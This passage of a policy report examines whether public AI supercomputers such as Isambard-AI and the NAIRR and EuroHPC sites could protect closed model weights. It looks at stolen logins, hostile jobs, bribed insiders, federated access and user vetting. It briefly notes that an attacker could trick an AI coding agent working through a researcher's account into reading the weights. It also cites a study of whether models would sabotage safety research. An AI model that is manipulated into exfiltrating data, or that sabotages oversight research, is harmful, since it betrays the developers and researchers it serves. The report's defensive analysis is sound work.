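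Other centres do publish such results. EPCC (2024), in Edinburgh, announced that it had passed its annual audit against ISO 27001 and two other standards. Bristol may have passed and not announced it, or may still be working towards certification. A developer could find out by asking Bristol for any certificates and the list of systems they cover. As with SP 800-171, though, a certificate wouldn't show which of RAND's attackers the machine could stop.

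### A stolen login

If an attacker infects a researcher's laptop and copies both the SSH certificate and the private key, the certificate gives access only to that researcher's projects and expires within about 12 hours. To reach weights in another project, the attacker still has to defeat the separation between accounts.

If the researcher's own project holds the weights, a thief could copy them before the 12-hour certificate expires. Copying a terabyte in that time takes about 185 megabits per second, less than 1% of the capacity of the original outside connections. An attacker who controls the laptop could also wait for the researcher to log in again. The published login steps check the person and the key, but don't check the laptop for malicious software.

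AI coding agents create a similar risk. BriCS provides an add-on that teaches agents such as Claude how to use Isambard. An agent working through a researcher's account can presumably read whatever the researcher can, so an attacker who tricks the agent may not need to steal the login. BriCS tells users they are responsible for whatever an AI system runs on their behalf, but this doesn't prevent theft.

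### A hostile job

A hostile job can come from a malicious user or from an honest one who has installed a poisoned software package. BriCS expects users to install most of their own software, because their needs vary too much for staff to do it. This is sensible for open research, but it means a lot of unfamiliar code runs on the machine.

File permissions and users' lack of administrator rights should stop ordinary misbehaviour. BriCS also limits most jobs to 24 hours, partly so that staff can install security patches without killing work that has been running for weeks. None of these measures guarantees protection against a flaw that staff don't know about. Bristol hasn't said publicly whether it clears a chip's memory between users, or how it would contain a program that gained control of a node.

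Users' software can also connect to the internet. BriCS explains how to avoid Hugging Face's limits on downloads from Isambard's shared internet address, so at least some nodes can make outgoing connections. A job that had gained access to the weights might be able to send them out by the same route. The FRIDGE design would block that route by cutting its nodes off from the internet.

The threat from other users' programs is the strongest reason for a separate tier. Bristol may have better isolation than it has described, and NIST's guidance accepts separation by software. But isolation is the least documented part of the system, and a developer would be relying on it to protect its most valuable asset, the model weights, from programs run by a few thousand strangers.

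### A compromised administrator or supplier

Hardware keys and temporary roles make an administrator's account much harder to steal than a password alone would. The separate security zone should also make it harder for an intruder to erase the evidence. These measures do less against a bribed administrator, who has a valid key and a legitimate role. Confidential computing could stop that administrator from reading the weights, but Isambard-AI's chips probably don't support it.

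The developer has to trust each of Isambard-AI's suppliers as much as its staff. AWS handles the administrators' identities, Cloudflare shields the web services, Tailscale connects the administrators and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the supercomputer. Each company is probably better at its speciality than a small university team would be.

The certificate authority is an especially attractive target because an attacker who controlled it could sign a certificate for any user, and the jump hosts would probably accept it. Alam and colleagues run it in the public cloud, away from the supercomputer, but they don't describe how they protect its signing key. They also don't explain what access the manufacturer's engineers have when they repair the machine. A developer would need to know both before sending any weights.

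### What the Institute has done on the machine

The Institute has used Isambard for research, and the published examples involve open models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the Institute and the research group EleutherAI tried to undo such models' safeguards by tampering with the models. *Deep Ignorance* describes running these experiments on "the Isambard compute cluster" but does not specify which Isambard machine.

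The Institute also gives other researchers time on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* includes a project by Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group, on whether science fiction can make AI systems misaligned. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Geodesic's researchers thank the Institute for access to the machine. They also thank OpenAI and Anthropic for API credits, which they used to generate training text and grade answers. So even with the Institute's support, they reached the closed models through the developers' own servers.

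The Institute does test closed models elsewhere. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research. The Institute could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. Such tests don't require a copy of the weights, and the Institute doesn't mention Isambard-AI in its account of them.

There is no public evidence that the Institute has held closed weights on Isambard-AI. It might have done so privately, since neither the Institute nor a developer would gain much from disclosing their location. Until one of them confirms it, the Institute's share of the machine shows only that a government body trusts Isambard-AI with some of its research.

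## How security is divided among the sites of NAIRR and EuroHPC

One university operates Isambard-AI, so a developer can take its security questions to one team. NAIRR and EuroHPC spread their computing over many organisations. In both programmes, a central body handles coordination and access, while each machine's operator is responsible for securing it. Neither programme seems able to promise a developer the same protection at every site, so a developer would have to assess the site that would hold its weights and everything that site shares with the others.

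### Who protects what in NAIRR

Private or federally funded organisations, which NSF calls resource providers, operate NAIRR's computers, datasets and services. They include universities, national laboratories and cloud companies. NSF has set out the duties of its own office and the new operations centre. The table's other rows are inferred from who controls the equipment.

| Organisation | Its part in security | Its limits |
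|---|---|---|
| NSF | Oversees the operations centre and can attach conditions to machines it funds | Does not run the machines |
| Operations centre | Sets security requirements for users, partners and resources, and protects the national portal | Has no money to run research machines or to choose which ones to fund |
| Universities with machines | Protect their own buildings, networks, storage and accounts | Standards vary with the machine and its funder |
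| National laboratories | Do the same under Department of Energy rules | Those rules stop at the laboratories |
| Cloud companies | Protect their data centres and cloud software | Research teams usually configure their own accounts, and can do it badly |

A common standard would most likely come from the operations centre. In its call for proposals, NSF asks the centre to establish "appropriate security requirements" while emphasising openness, reciprocity and transparency. The centre could therefore set strict rules or mild ones. It must also have leaders with experience in cybersecurity and research security, which concerns risks such as foreign interference.

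However, the centre has little power to enforce what it writes. NSF won't pay it to run the competitions that select and fund NAIRR's machines, so it can't withhold money from a site with poor security. It could presumably ask NSF to keep such a site off the portal. Its award is up to $35 million over up to five years, or about $7 million a year, which must cover the portal, training, outreach and coordination as well as security. Serious tests of dozens of sites by skilled attackers would quickly use up that budget.

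The early deadlines don't push the centre towards security either. Within three months it must give NSF plans for operations, communications, the portal and its dealings with partners. None of the milestones for the first two years names a security standard. NSF's suggested measures of success include the numbers of users, patents and start-ups but not incidents or audit results, though the centre may add its own.

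No common minimum security standard appears to bind every NAIRR provider today. Many follow demanding rules for other reasons. A university that handles sensitive government information may have to meet SP 800-171 under a contract, and a national laboratory follows its department's rules. But a developer can't assume that a machine meets either set of rules just because it belongs to NAIRR.

Congress could change this by writing a minimum security standard into law, but it had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF offered funding for the centre in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. Without a statute, the centre has to rely on agreements with the providers. Because the companies in the pilot contribute their resources in kind and can stop if they find the requirements too expensive, any minimum that everyone accepts will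 probably be low.

San Diego and Texas, which will run the centre, operate large research machines themselves. They have a good idea of what a computing centre can realistically do, but they would be setting requirements for their own organisations. A developer would find an outside assessor more convincing. The number of sites may also grow, since NSF wants the centre to coordinate with new state and regional hubs that expand access to computing.

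Even laboratories under the same department can offer very different services. A developer who inspected Oak Ridge's CITADEL enclave would learn almost nothing about whether to trust Argonne's inference service.

### Who protects what in EuroHPC

The European programme has a firmer legal structure. A regulation established the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking and gave it the task of developing a "federated, secure, hyperconnected" computing network. EuroHPC JU's *Descriptive Document* (2023), from the tender for a platform to connect its machines, defines who does what:

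- A **hosting consortium** is a group of participating states that contribute to buying and running a supercomputer.
- A **hosting entity** is the organisation, such as a national computing centre, that the Joint Undertaking selects to host and operate it.
- A **hosting site** is the physical facility where the hosting entity does this.
- The **federation platform** gives users a single point of entry to the supercomputers and data services. The Joint Undertaking owns it and pays a contractor to supply it, with a budget of up to €20 million.

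The hosting entity is therefore the organisation closest to any weights. It controls the room, the administrators and the storage, regardless of what the Joint Undertaking owns or pays for. Hosts also differ in small practices that matter to a security team. For example, EuroHPC JU notes that how much data processing users can do on the login nodes depends on the site.

The regulation's statement of purpose makes security an aim for the network as a whole. It doesn't specify how many people at a host may hold administrator rights or how to separate two tenants. The Joint Undertaking may set some of those details when it buys a machine. When EuroHPC JU invited bids for an AI-optimised supercomputer for Discoverer, in Bulgaria, it listed data security, performance and ease of use among the areas in which bids should outperform existing systems. That should produce a better machine in Bulgaria,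 but it doesn't change security at the other hosts.

EU cybersecurity law comes closer to setting a common minimum. The main law, the NIS2 directive, requires the organisations it covers to manage security risks, including those from suppliers. They must also give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

NIS2 is a directive, so each member state writes its own law implementing it, and hosts in different countries may face somewhat different duties. Its definition of a research organisation also excludes educational institutions, although a member state can choose to include them. A university that runs a supercomputer could therefore fall outside rules that apply to a national computing company with a similar machine, depending on the country and on what other services the university provides.

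The reporting deadlines also suit governments better than model developers. A host has 24 hours after noticing an incident to send its first warning to the national authorities, but a thief could copy a model in minutes. A developer that wanted to be told within an hour would have to arrange that with the host.

Security within EuroHPC depends heavily on the host, as LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany show. CSC, which hosts LUMI, runs its services for sensitive data separately from it, and JUPITER's chips probably lack confidential computing. LUMI uses AMD chips and JUPITER uses NVIDIA chips, so the two hosts couldn't simply adopt the same technical controls. EuroHPC membership doesn't settle which would be safer, so a developer would have to ask each host which certificates it holds, exactly which systems they cover, how it separates tenants and how it plans to respond to a theft.

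### What the gigafactory tender requires

The Joint Undertaking has made much more detailed demands of the planned AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invites consortia of companies and public bodies to bid for up to seven gigafactories. Four would eventually have the equivalent of at least 75,000 NVIDIA H100 chips each, and the other three at least 100,000 each. JUPITER, the largest AI factory machine, has about 24,000 by the same measure.

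These requirements apply to gigafactory bidders and, later, the winners, but not to the nineteen existing AI factories. The specifications mention the AI factories mainly as a size comparison and as partners that a gigafactory might connect to. A host of an existing machine may lead a bid, but the requirements would then cover only the new gigafactory.

Bidders still have time to design for them. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets deadlines of 3 December 2026 for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones, and notes that the published documents are otherwise unchanged. Winners have up to 18 months after signing to open, so the first gigafactories could realistically open in late 2028.

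#### Security measures and how much they count

Each gigafactory must have an ISO 27001 certificate or a dated plan to get one. This is the only security certificate that EuroHPC JU calls a minimum. Evaluators will also score bids on several measures that would help to protect weights:

- Sensitive work can run in dedicated areas, including enclaves and "air-gapped" zones, which have no connection to other networks. Each area should have its own logins, encryption keys and monitoring.
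- The hardware offers confidential computing and keeps different users' data apart.
- Training, storage and management traffic travel separately.
- The operator has a plan to replace encryption that quantum computers may one day break.
- The site has physical security from its outer fence to the individual racks.

A consortium that did all of this well would have many of the parts of a separate tier, but the scoring gives bidders only a modest reason to exceed the minimum. Security shares 15 of the 100 technical points with user support and other aspects of service. Technical points make up 40% of the score in the first part of the evaluation, so service and security together are worth at most 6 points out of 100. A bidder needs 9 of the 15 points to pass, and going from a bare pass to full marks would add only 2.4 points to the score. European added value and technological independence are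 worth up to 12 points.

A separate tier would also need a very different network. EuroHPC JU expects a gigafactory to have outside connections of around 5 to 10 terabits per second from its first day. At 5 terabits per second, the connection could carry a one-terabyte model out in 1.6 seconds. The storage system probably couldn't supply the files that fast, but the connection itself wouldn't slow a thief down. Weights would have to sit in one of the air-gapped zones or behind a separate, much slower link.

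The tender also doesn't require a gigafactory to handle classified information. It calls for stronger measures where a site supports military research or simulations of critical infrastructure, so a consortium could build something suitable for a developer worried about foreign intelligence services. But the specifications don't identify the attacker these measures should stop, so a developer would have to ask which of RAND's security levels the zone was meant to reach.

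#### Control by companies outside the EU

Much of the tender aims to stop foreign governments from using their own laws to reach European data. Every bid needs a coordinator that EU organisations or citizens control. EuroHPC JU defines control broadly, so a foreign company could have it through special voting rights, board appointments, loans or commercial contracts, as well as a majority of the shares. The coordinator must lead the project in practice, not just handle its paperwork.

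The rule for the hosting entity is looser and requires only that it be established in an EU member state. Companies from many other countries, including OECD members, can join a consortium or work as subcontractors. The operator must still keep critical work, such as system administration, inside the EU and assign it to qualified staff from the coordinator or the hosting entity.

These rules would help against a foreign court order served on the operator or its suppliers. They do less for an American developer's weights, since the developer keeps its own copy and remains subject to American law. They also don't prevent theft, since an administrator who is an EU citizen and works in the EU for an EU company could still take a bribe.

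#### Users' own models

In the tender, EuroHPC JU comes close to discussing closed weights when it argues that industrial customers will bring their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if their proprietary AI models "remain under their exclusive control and governance". This could describe a developer that rents chips to run its own closed model. It fits outside research less well, because a researcher with white-box access also needs some control over the model.

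Under the tender, a cloud company that rents part of a gigafactory as an "anchor customer", meaning a large commercial tenant, can run that part in its own way and may be exempt from the conditions on European control and data location. The company is responsible for the data in its part, while the operator has to prevent leaks through the shared infrastructure. All users of the rented part must still be screened. A developer could therefore keep its weights in a gigafactory under its own security rules, but this would give public researchers no right to study them there.

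The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU) and national governments will buy computing time for public users. At first, they plan to use 40% of that time at the larger sites, and 50% at the medium ones, for ready-made, high-level services. According to EuroHPC JU, these would give users access to "pre-hosted" foundation models, "either open-source or commercial". Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that users can adapt to many tasks.

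This is the nearest thing to an official European proposal for hosting closed models on a publicly supported machine. However, a gigafactory's "commercial" models could be ones that anyone can download, as Argonne's turned out to be. The service is also for public administrations and small companies that want to use AI without building it, so it would give them answers but no access to the model's internals. Still, an operator contracted to serve a closed frontier model would have to work out how to store it safely, and researchers could build on that experience.

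### Which weaknesses spread and which stay local

A developer that finds a well-protected site still has to check what that site accepts from the rest of the programme. Both NAIRR and EuroHPC are building central access points because researchers dislike applying separately to every machine, but attackers can use these access points too.

With federated login, for example, a thief might steal a researcher's university password and get past any second check the university makes. The university then confirms the login to the central platform, which passes the confirmation to the hosting site. Each system has worked as designed, but the thief now has the researcher's permissions on the supercomputer. Excellent locks and administrators at the hosting site don't prevent this, because the site relies on the login checks of every university in the federation, including the least careful.

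The table shows this and other ways a security problem could spread. These are inferences from how shared services work, because neither programme has published a full account of its connections.

| What the sites share | How a problem could spread | What a site holding weights could do |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | A stolen home account works at every site that accepts it | Issue its own hardware keys and require them as well |
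| Portal | An intruder adds a false member to an approved project, and sites create an account for them | Confirm every new member with the project leader by another route |
| Software | One flaw, or one poisoned package, reaches every site that installs it | Allow a short list of programs that its own staff have checked |
| Suppliers | A thief steals one company's maintenance access and uses it on several customers' machines | Open supplier access only while staff are watching |

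Other weaknesses mostly affect only the site where they occur. A broken door lock in Spain doesn't expose a storage system in Finland, and neither does a badly configured network or a bribed administrator, as long as each site has its own administrator accounts. A central team that could log in to every machine would remove that separation, so a programme that pools its administrators to save money should exclude the site that holds the weights.

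Central services can help defenders too. If a university discovers a stolen account and someone passes on the warning quickly, a shared platform could block the account everywhere at once, whereas separate sites would each have to hear about the theft and act. A portal also gives a programme one place to require more secure logins from thousands of users.

EuroHPC's sites will probably share more over time. EuroHPC JU will reward gigafactory bidders whose software works with the federation platform and whose plans to connect with the AI factories add value. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts nineteen AI factories and thirteen associated "antennas", so a gigafactory that joined them all would be connected to many other sites. In the United States, NSF wants the NAIRR portal to become a "one stop shop" and asks the operations centre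 to protect it with user access controls and other safeguards "as appropriate".

### One certified site or a higher standard everywhere

To host closed weights, a programme could raise the security standard at all its sites or bring one site up to the level a developer needs. Raising every site is attractive for a public programme because no country or university would be privileged, researchers could use the nearest machine, and everyone's data would be safer.

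It would also be very hard to do. If each of the nineteen AI factories had an independent 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance of at least one break-in somewhere would be 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or about 32%. Any one of those break-ins could be enough to expose the weights if every site held them. If only one site held them, the risk of a break-in there would be 2% a year, even if security at the other eighteen never improved.

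The shared services add to that 2%. If the common login adds another 1% risk, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. Better local security might cut the site's own risk from 2% to 0.5%, which would bring the total down to about 1.5%, two-thirds of it from the login. These figures are invented, but they show why certifying a site but leaving it connected to the programme's ordinary login would waste much of the effort.

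A single site therefore looks like the better choice, if it has its own logins, administrators and list of approved software. Researchers elsewhere could still use it remotely or send experiments for its staff to run. The central portal could advertise the facility and take applications, as long as approval there didn't automatically create an account on the machine that held the weights.

"Certified" would have to mean more than holding an ISO 27001 certificate, because an organisation chooses which of its systems that certificate covers. It may cover an office network or a cloud service and leave out the supercomputer. A developer would want an independent assessor to name the machine, rooms and staff involved, and to arrange a trial theft. The assessor would also have to return after major changes, since a new login system or storage cabinet could invalidate the earlier result.

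Neither programme has to bring the other sites up to that level, but both would benefit from requiring every site to add a second check at login, install urgent security patches by a deadline and warn other sites about stolen accounts within hours. These rules would reduce the problems that spread between sites, and most centres could follow them without slowing their users much.

The harder objection to a single site is political. States that help pay for EuroHPC machines may resent a facility that another country controls, and NAIRR exists partly to spread resources beyond the few institutions that already have them. But a site for closed weights wouldn't need to be large, and the programme could open the site to researchers from anywhere the programme serves. Oak Ridge and CSC would be sensible sites to start with because they already handle sensitive data.

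## How users are checked before they get access

NAIRR, AIRR and the EuroHPC AI factories mostly check whether a project is eligible and workable, and rely on employers and project leads to vouch for the people working on it. There is no sign that any of them routinely checks ordinary users' personal backgrounds. These checks are reasonable for open research, but a researcher who runs their own code against closed weights has an insider's access, and a developer would learn little from them about whether to trust that person.

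### Five checks that people call vetting

People use the word "vetting" for several different checks:

- **Identity:** whether someone is who they claim to be.
- **Current affiliation:** whether they still work or study where they say they do.
- **Merit of the project:** whether the work deserves the computing time and the team can do it.
- **Sanctions and export restrictions:** whether the law forbids giving this person access to the machine or to what they could learn from it.
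- **Personal background:** whether their history, finances or connections suggest that they might steal, or that someone could pressure them into it.

A spy with a real university post and a good research proposal would pass the identity, affiliation and merit checks, and probably the sanctions check. Only a background check is meant to catch such a person, and it can also fail, because people with clean records sometimes take bribes later.

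The table shows who makes each check and when. "Unknown" marks points that the programmes' guidance to applicants leaves open.

| Check | NAIRR | AIRR (Isambard-AI) | EuroHPC AI factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Applicant gives an institutional email address; how each machine's operator checks users is unknown | Home university, at login; an emailed code and a second factor for people without a university login | Home institution, at login, where the host uses MyAccessID; otherwise unknown |
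| Current affiliation | Applicant lists everyone's employer in the proposal; later checks unknown | Project lead, when inviting someone, from a list of approved email domains | Assessors check the applicant's eligibility before the award; checks on colleagues unknown |
| Merit of the project | At least two reviewers, before the award | One member of the delivery team on the Gateway route, before the award | Assessors, before the award; no competition on the Playground route |
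| Sanctions and export restrictions | Applicant declares restricted code and data; screening of people unknown | Applicant answers compliance questions; funder and hosting site check before access | Probably varies by host; at CSC, users and project managers confirm it themselves |
| Personal background | None published, though a few facilities require citizenship | None published | Unknown |

### NAIRR's rules and reviewers

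Everyone on a NAIRR project must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, according to Dahan. Only a few resources require US citizenship. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists universities, non-profits, government agencies and small businesses with federal grants among the eligible organisations, and rules out applications from personal email addresses.

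These rules date from the pilot. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* mentions no change to eligibility under the new operations centre.

A standard NAIRR proposal is under three pages. At least two reviewers judge whether it fits NAIRR's priorities, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team is experienced, ready to start and in need of the computing it requests. A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches successful projects to machines. Applicants hear within three months, and getting access to the machine takes another one to three weeks. For a shorter trial on one resource, applicants fill in an online form and get an answer within two weeks.

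NAIRR reviews the science of a standard project more closely than the quick British and European routes do, but none of the published criteria addresses the risk that a team member might steal something. For classroom projects, reviewers assess the course. Dahan's sample application requests access for 150 students, and it would be impractical to investigate each of them for a few weeks of homework.

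The matching committee would be useful for closed weights because the site holding them would have a say before any award. It could also cause a conflict, because applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from its private partners. A researcher planning to look for faults in a company's model might well want that, but the company would want to know who would handle its weights.

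### The compliance steps in AIRRPORT

In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) runs several routes onto AIRR's machines. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes the Gateway route, which gives researchers up to 10,000 GPU hours to use within three months. The project lead's employment contract must outlast the project. One member of the delivery team gives each application a light-touch review and places it in one of three tiers. UKRI then allocates time partly at random, favouring applicants who haven't used AIRR before, and aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply.

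Favouring newcomers is a good way to share out a public computer, but a programme for closed weights would want to favour people with a long record of careful work. The larger Innovator route comes closer, since UKRI expects applicants to have already used a Gateway award or treats their first month as a trial. A weights programme could similarly ask teams to prove themselves on an open model first.

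AIRRPORT, the system behind the shared portal, also takes each application through a set of compliance steps. Alam divides them roughly like this:

1. The applicant supplies information for compliance checks. On the Gateway route this goes on a form that UKRI's assessors don't score.
2. The allocator, which is the body running the call for applications, assesses the project and checks the compliance information.
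3. The capacity owner, apparently the funder whose share of the machine the project will use, approves compliance and leaves a record for auditors.
4. The service provider, such as Bristol, makes its own checks, gives users its access terms and controls their access.
5. While the project runs, the service provider keeps logs and the capacity owner can order an audit at any time.

At least three organisations can stop a project, but their checks start from what the applicant tells them, and the University of Bristol relies on those answers being accurate. The university also makes the user's institution responsible for ensuring that everyone who gets access complies with export controls.

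The British government uses the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) to decide whether academics, researchers and students from abroad can join work that might be relevant to weapons proliferation. Northeastern University London's *Export Control Guidance* (2025) explains that ATAS covers people entering the UK, whereas export control covers knowledge and material leaving it, so approval under one doesn't satisfy the other. ATAS doesn't screen British researchers, so a developer couldn't rely on it to identify one with large debts.

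For sensitive data that belongs to someone else, Alam adds steps for the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data. The controller approves access and reviews it periodically, and the service provider handles identity details on the controller's behalf. A model developer could take the controller's role and approve each person who would have access to the weights. In February 2026 the AIRRPORT team was still working on these steps.

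### What a MyAccessID login proves

Isambard-AI relies on MyAccessID to identify academics. This login service is run by GÉANT, the organisation behind Europe's shared research network, and is also widely used by EuroHPC. After a researcher logs in through their university, MyAccessID passes on identity details such as their name and email address.

A successful login shows that someone used a particular university account, but not how carefully the university checked the account holder's identity when it opened the account, or how quickly it closes accounts when people leave. eduGAIN, the network that links national academic login systems, lets each university decide which details to release. MyAccessID requires a usable minimum, but MyAccessID UK's *FAQ* says that computing centres must still decide who may use their machines. GÉANT offers stronger identity verification and multi-factor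 login only as a pilot.

This is still decent evidence for open research. A university usually knows its staff far better than a distant computing centre could. If the university closes a departing researcher's account, the researcher can't log in to any connected machine. When someone misuses a machine, the computing centre can block them and report them to their university.

MyAccessID UK also reports that the Bristol and Cambridge teams "have gone through" assessments against the government's Cyber Assessment Framework. It does not give the results or name the assessor, so a developer would have to ask for both.

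Company staff and researchers at unconnected institutions instead use an account with Amazon's identity service, which Bristol sets up within three working days of their joining a project. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *AWS IdP of Last Resort Accounts*, the user enters a code sent to their email address, registers a second factor and chooses a password. The instructions don't mention any identity document. Cambridge had a similar process for Dawn, which Zenith has since replaced. The University of Cambridge's *User Dawn Access* explains that the user emailed the service desk with the name of their organisation and the address they would use.

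These accounts could keep working after an engineer leaves a company. The engineer loses the company mailbox but may keep the password and the phone used as a second factor, and could then log in until the project lead or Bristol found out. University logins mostly avoid this weakness.

Bristol can also accept logins from a particular employer. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Setup* tells staff of the AI Security Institute to log in with their Institute accounts. A separate tier could use the same arrangement, with a login service that holds accounts only for people who have passed the tier's checks.

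### Two days or four in Europe

EuroHPC JU designed its quickest routes for small companies that can't wait months for access. The Playground route is for newcomers and companies that need little computing time. Assessors take applications in order of arrival and spend at most two working days checking eligibility and technical fit, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Companies that already know how to use supercomputers can take the Fast Lane. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days for up to 50,000 GPU hours. Both routes offer access to a single machine for up to three months.

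A user with 50,000 GPU hours could run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. With 80 GB of memory each, those GPUs could hold a one-terabyte model. EuroHPC JU separates the two routes by users' experience and computing needs, not by how sensitive their work is.

Two days is enough time to confirm that a company is in an eligible country and that its software will run, but far too little to find out who really controls the company or to speak to its engineers' former employers.

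Eligibility depends on where an applicant is established or located. For the EU's share of time on the older EuroHPC machines, EuroHPC JU accepts applicants from 44 countries and territories, including Iceland, Israel and Tunisia. This wide list suits a scientific programme, but export restrictions might limit a developer's ability to give people in some of those places access to its model.

Hosts may add their own checks. In Finland, CSC's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2025) requires users of its research services to confirm that they aren't on a sanctions list or affiliated with organisations operating in sanctioned countries. The project manager must also make sure no project member is on a sanctions list. It isn't clear whether these rules cover people who get time on LUMI through EuroHPC JU.

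### One lead researcher and five colleagues

Suppose a university researcher wants to study an open model with five colleagues. Three work at the same university: a postdoc, a doctoral student from abroad and a software engineer. The other two are a professor at a second university and an engineer at a small company.

In Britain, UKRI reviews the application, and the lead then invites the other five by email, which no one else can do. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Managing awards and projects* says that by adding someone, the lead "confirms that they have conducted the required due diligence" on that person and takes responsibility for what they do. Each email address must usually belong to a domain on an approved list, which the allocator draws up from the people named in the application. If the lead left the small company out of the application, they must ask the allocator to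 add its domain.

Bristol approves most additions automatically, and a person reviews the rest, usually within 72 hours. If both universities are connected to MyAccessID, they confirm the names and email addresses of all five academics, including the lead. The company engineer only has to prove that they have access to a company email account. The doctoral student may have needed ATAS approval before coming to Britain, but the published process includes no background checks on the other five people.

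Most of Isambard-AI's users probably got access through a project lead's invitation. There were about 1,000 projects with one lead each, so around 3,000 of the first year's 4,000 users must have been invited.

The American lead has to name all six people in the proposal, including students, with their titles, employers and roles, so reviewers see the whole team before they approve anything. The doctoral student's nationality matters only if the team wants to use a restricted federal facility. The company engineer may not qualify, since Dahan says only that commercial organisations "may be eligible". At this stage, the lead and the employers vouch for everyone. The machine's operator decides whether to check identity or background further, under rules that differ from site to site.

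In Europe the company engineer would have to lead, because Playground and Fast Lane are for industry. EuroHPC JU would check that the company was eligible, but it doesn't say in its descriptions of the two routes what it wants to know about the five academics. Where the host uses MyAccessID, their universities would confirm their names. If the host were CSC and its ordinary rules applied, the engineer would also have to check that none of them was on a sanctions list. The main person vouching for the group would then be an employee of a start-up that had applied to EuroHPC JU days earlier.

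### Accreditation for sensitive data

In sensitive-data research, someone other than the project lead usually decides whether each person is fit to handle the data. Under FRIDGE, for example, the operator of the trusted research environment makes that decision.

Britain also has a national scheme for research on de-identified government data, under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers who have suitable qualifications or experience, complete its training and sign a declaration. A panel reviews their projects separately. Unlike a project lead's invitation, accreditation gives the data owner an independent judgement about each person. Researchers also have more to lose, because one serious breach can bar them from using data in future projects.

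Accreditation of this kind mainly shows that a researcher is competent and understands the rules. It works well against carelessness, which causes many data leaks, but an accredited researcher could still be working for a foreign government.

The US Census Bureau goes further by requiring outside researchers who want to use its confidential records to pass a background check and swear a lifelong oath to protect the data. So academics will accept a background check when the data is valuable enough, and a public body can run such checks without putting every researcher through the clearance needed for nuclear secrets. A programme for closed weights could start with these checks and add questions about foreign funding and links to rival developers.

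These checks would take much longer than two or four days, but a researcher would need them only once every few years. The portal could record the result, so an accredited researcher could join a second project without repeating the checks.

### Whether a narrow interface makes trust unnecessary

Supporters of remote access reasonably reply that who the users are matters much less if the site strictly limits what anyone can take out. If users receive only short answers, a spy can take little of the model, and no more than an honest professor could. Limits on the interface also still apply when an attacker controls an honest researcher's laptop, a threat that background checks do nothing about.

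The reply is largely right about stealing weights through prompts or a fixed set of small measurements, as long as the interface has no serious flaws. But the site still needs to know how many different people are using it. If each user can take out 10 GB of results a year, a thief with one account would need 100 years to collect a terabyte, even if every byte helped rebuild the weights. With 100 false accounts, the thief would need one year. An emailed code wouldn't prevent this, because anyone who controls a company's email domain can create 100 mailboxes.

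A cap on all users' combined output would solve that problem, but one user could then use up the whole allowance. Verifying identity is therefore more useful than a background check for narrow interfaces.

An interface also can't make every output safe. Researchers might need a version of the model without safety training, or might fine-tune it remotely to see whether it can help with a cyberattack. The weights would stay at the site, but the user could leave with working attack code. The site would have to trust the user's intentions, or at least have staff read the results before releasing them.

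Trust in the user matters most when researchers run their own code where it can read the weights or take away a fine-tuned copy, and nearly as much when they take away large files of raw activations. Staff could review each researcher's code before running it, but then the site has to trust its reviewers to spot well-hidden malicious code. The administrators and the programmers who build the interface need at least as much checking as the researchers, since they can bypass the interface's limits.

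Remote experiments on activations require more trust when researchers can export more detail. Exporting a few averages from a fixed list carries little risk, but exporting exact values for any input the researcher chooses carries nearly as much risk as downloading the weights.

For people who only send prompts to a normal, safety-trained model, a programme could keep its current project reviews and add proper proof of identity. Anyone who runs their own code against the weights should also need independent accreditation, a background check and regular reviews. A project lead shouldn't be able to give a colleague that second kind of access just by typing an email address into a portal.

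## What the contracts and public duties allow

A developer could probably put closed weights on Isambard-AI today without breaking the machine's rules, provided its own government allowed their export. Doing so without a special agreement would be unwise, because the University of Bristol makes no general promise to keep users' files secret and would normally owe the developer at most £1,000 if the weights leaked. The developer would also need special agreements to use NAIRR or EuroHPC, partly because both expect publicly supported research to be open.

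### What Isambard-AI's users agree to

When people sign up for Isambard-AI, they accept a contract between the University of Bristol and their employer. Everything they upload counts as "Material", which would include model weights and any results computed from them. The university gains no ownership of Material, and users don't have to publish what they upload, so a developer wouldn't lose its rights to a model by uploading it.

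The contract offers little protection against theft. The university provides the machine "as is" and promises only reasonable steps to stop files from being lost or corrupted, which wouldn't cover a stolen copy. It takes no responsibility for unauthorised access to an account, and BriCS leaves users to secure their own data and applications. The university doesn't back up users' files, though, so there should be fewer copies to guard.

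The £1,000 limit covers all claims together, even when the university has been negligent, and is a tiny fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop. The university also excludes liability for lost profits, lost business and damage to reputation. English law might override the limit in some circumstances, but a successful lawsuit wouldn't recover stolen weights. Users must also cover the university's costs if someone else sues over their use of the machine, so a developer that signed up as a user might have to pay the university's legal bills if someone harmed by the stolen model sued.

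If academics uploaded the weights, the contract would be between their employer and the university that runs the machine. Users promise not to breach any duty of confidentiality, so a researcher who leaked the model would break the university's terms as well as any agreement with the developer. But the developer would have no contract with the university.

The university may also share details of a project or its "Materials" with UKRI, or with the government or a court when the law requires it. The wording doesn't make clear whether UKRI could ask for the files themselves or only a description of them, which a developer would want to know before sending a model.

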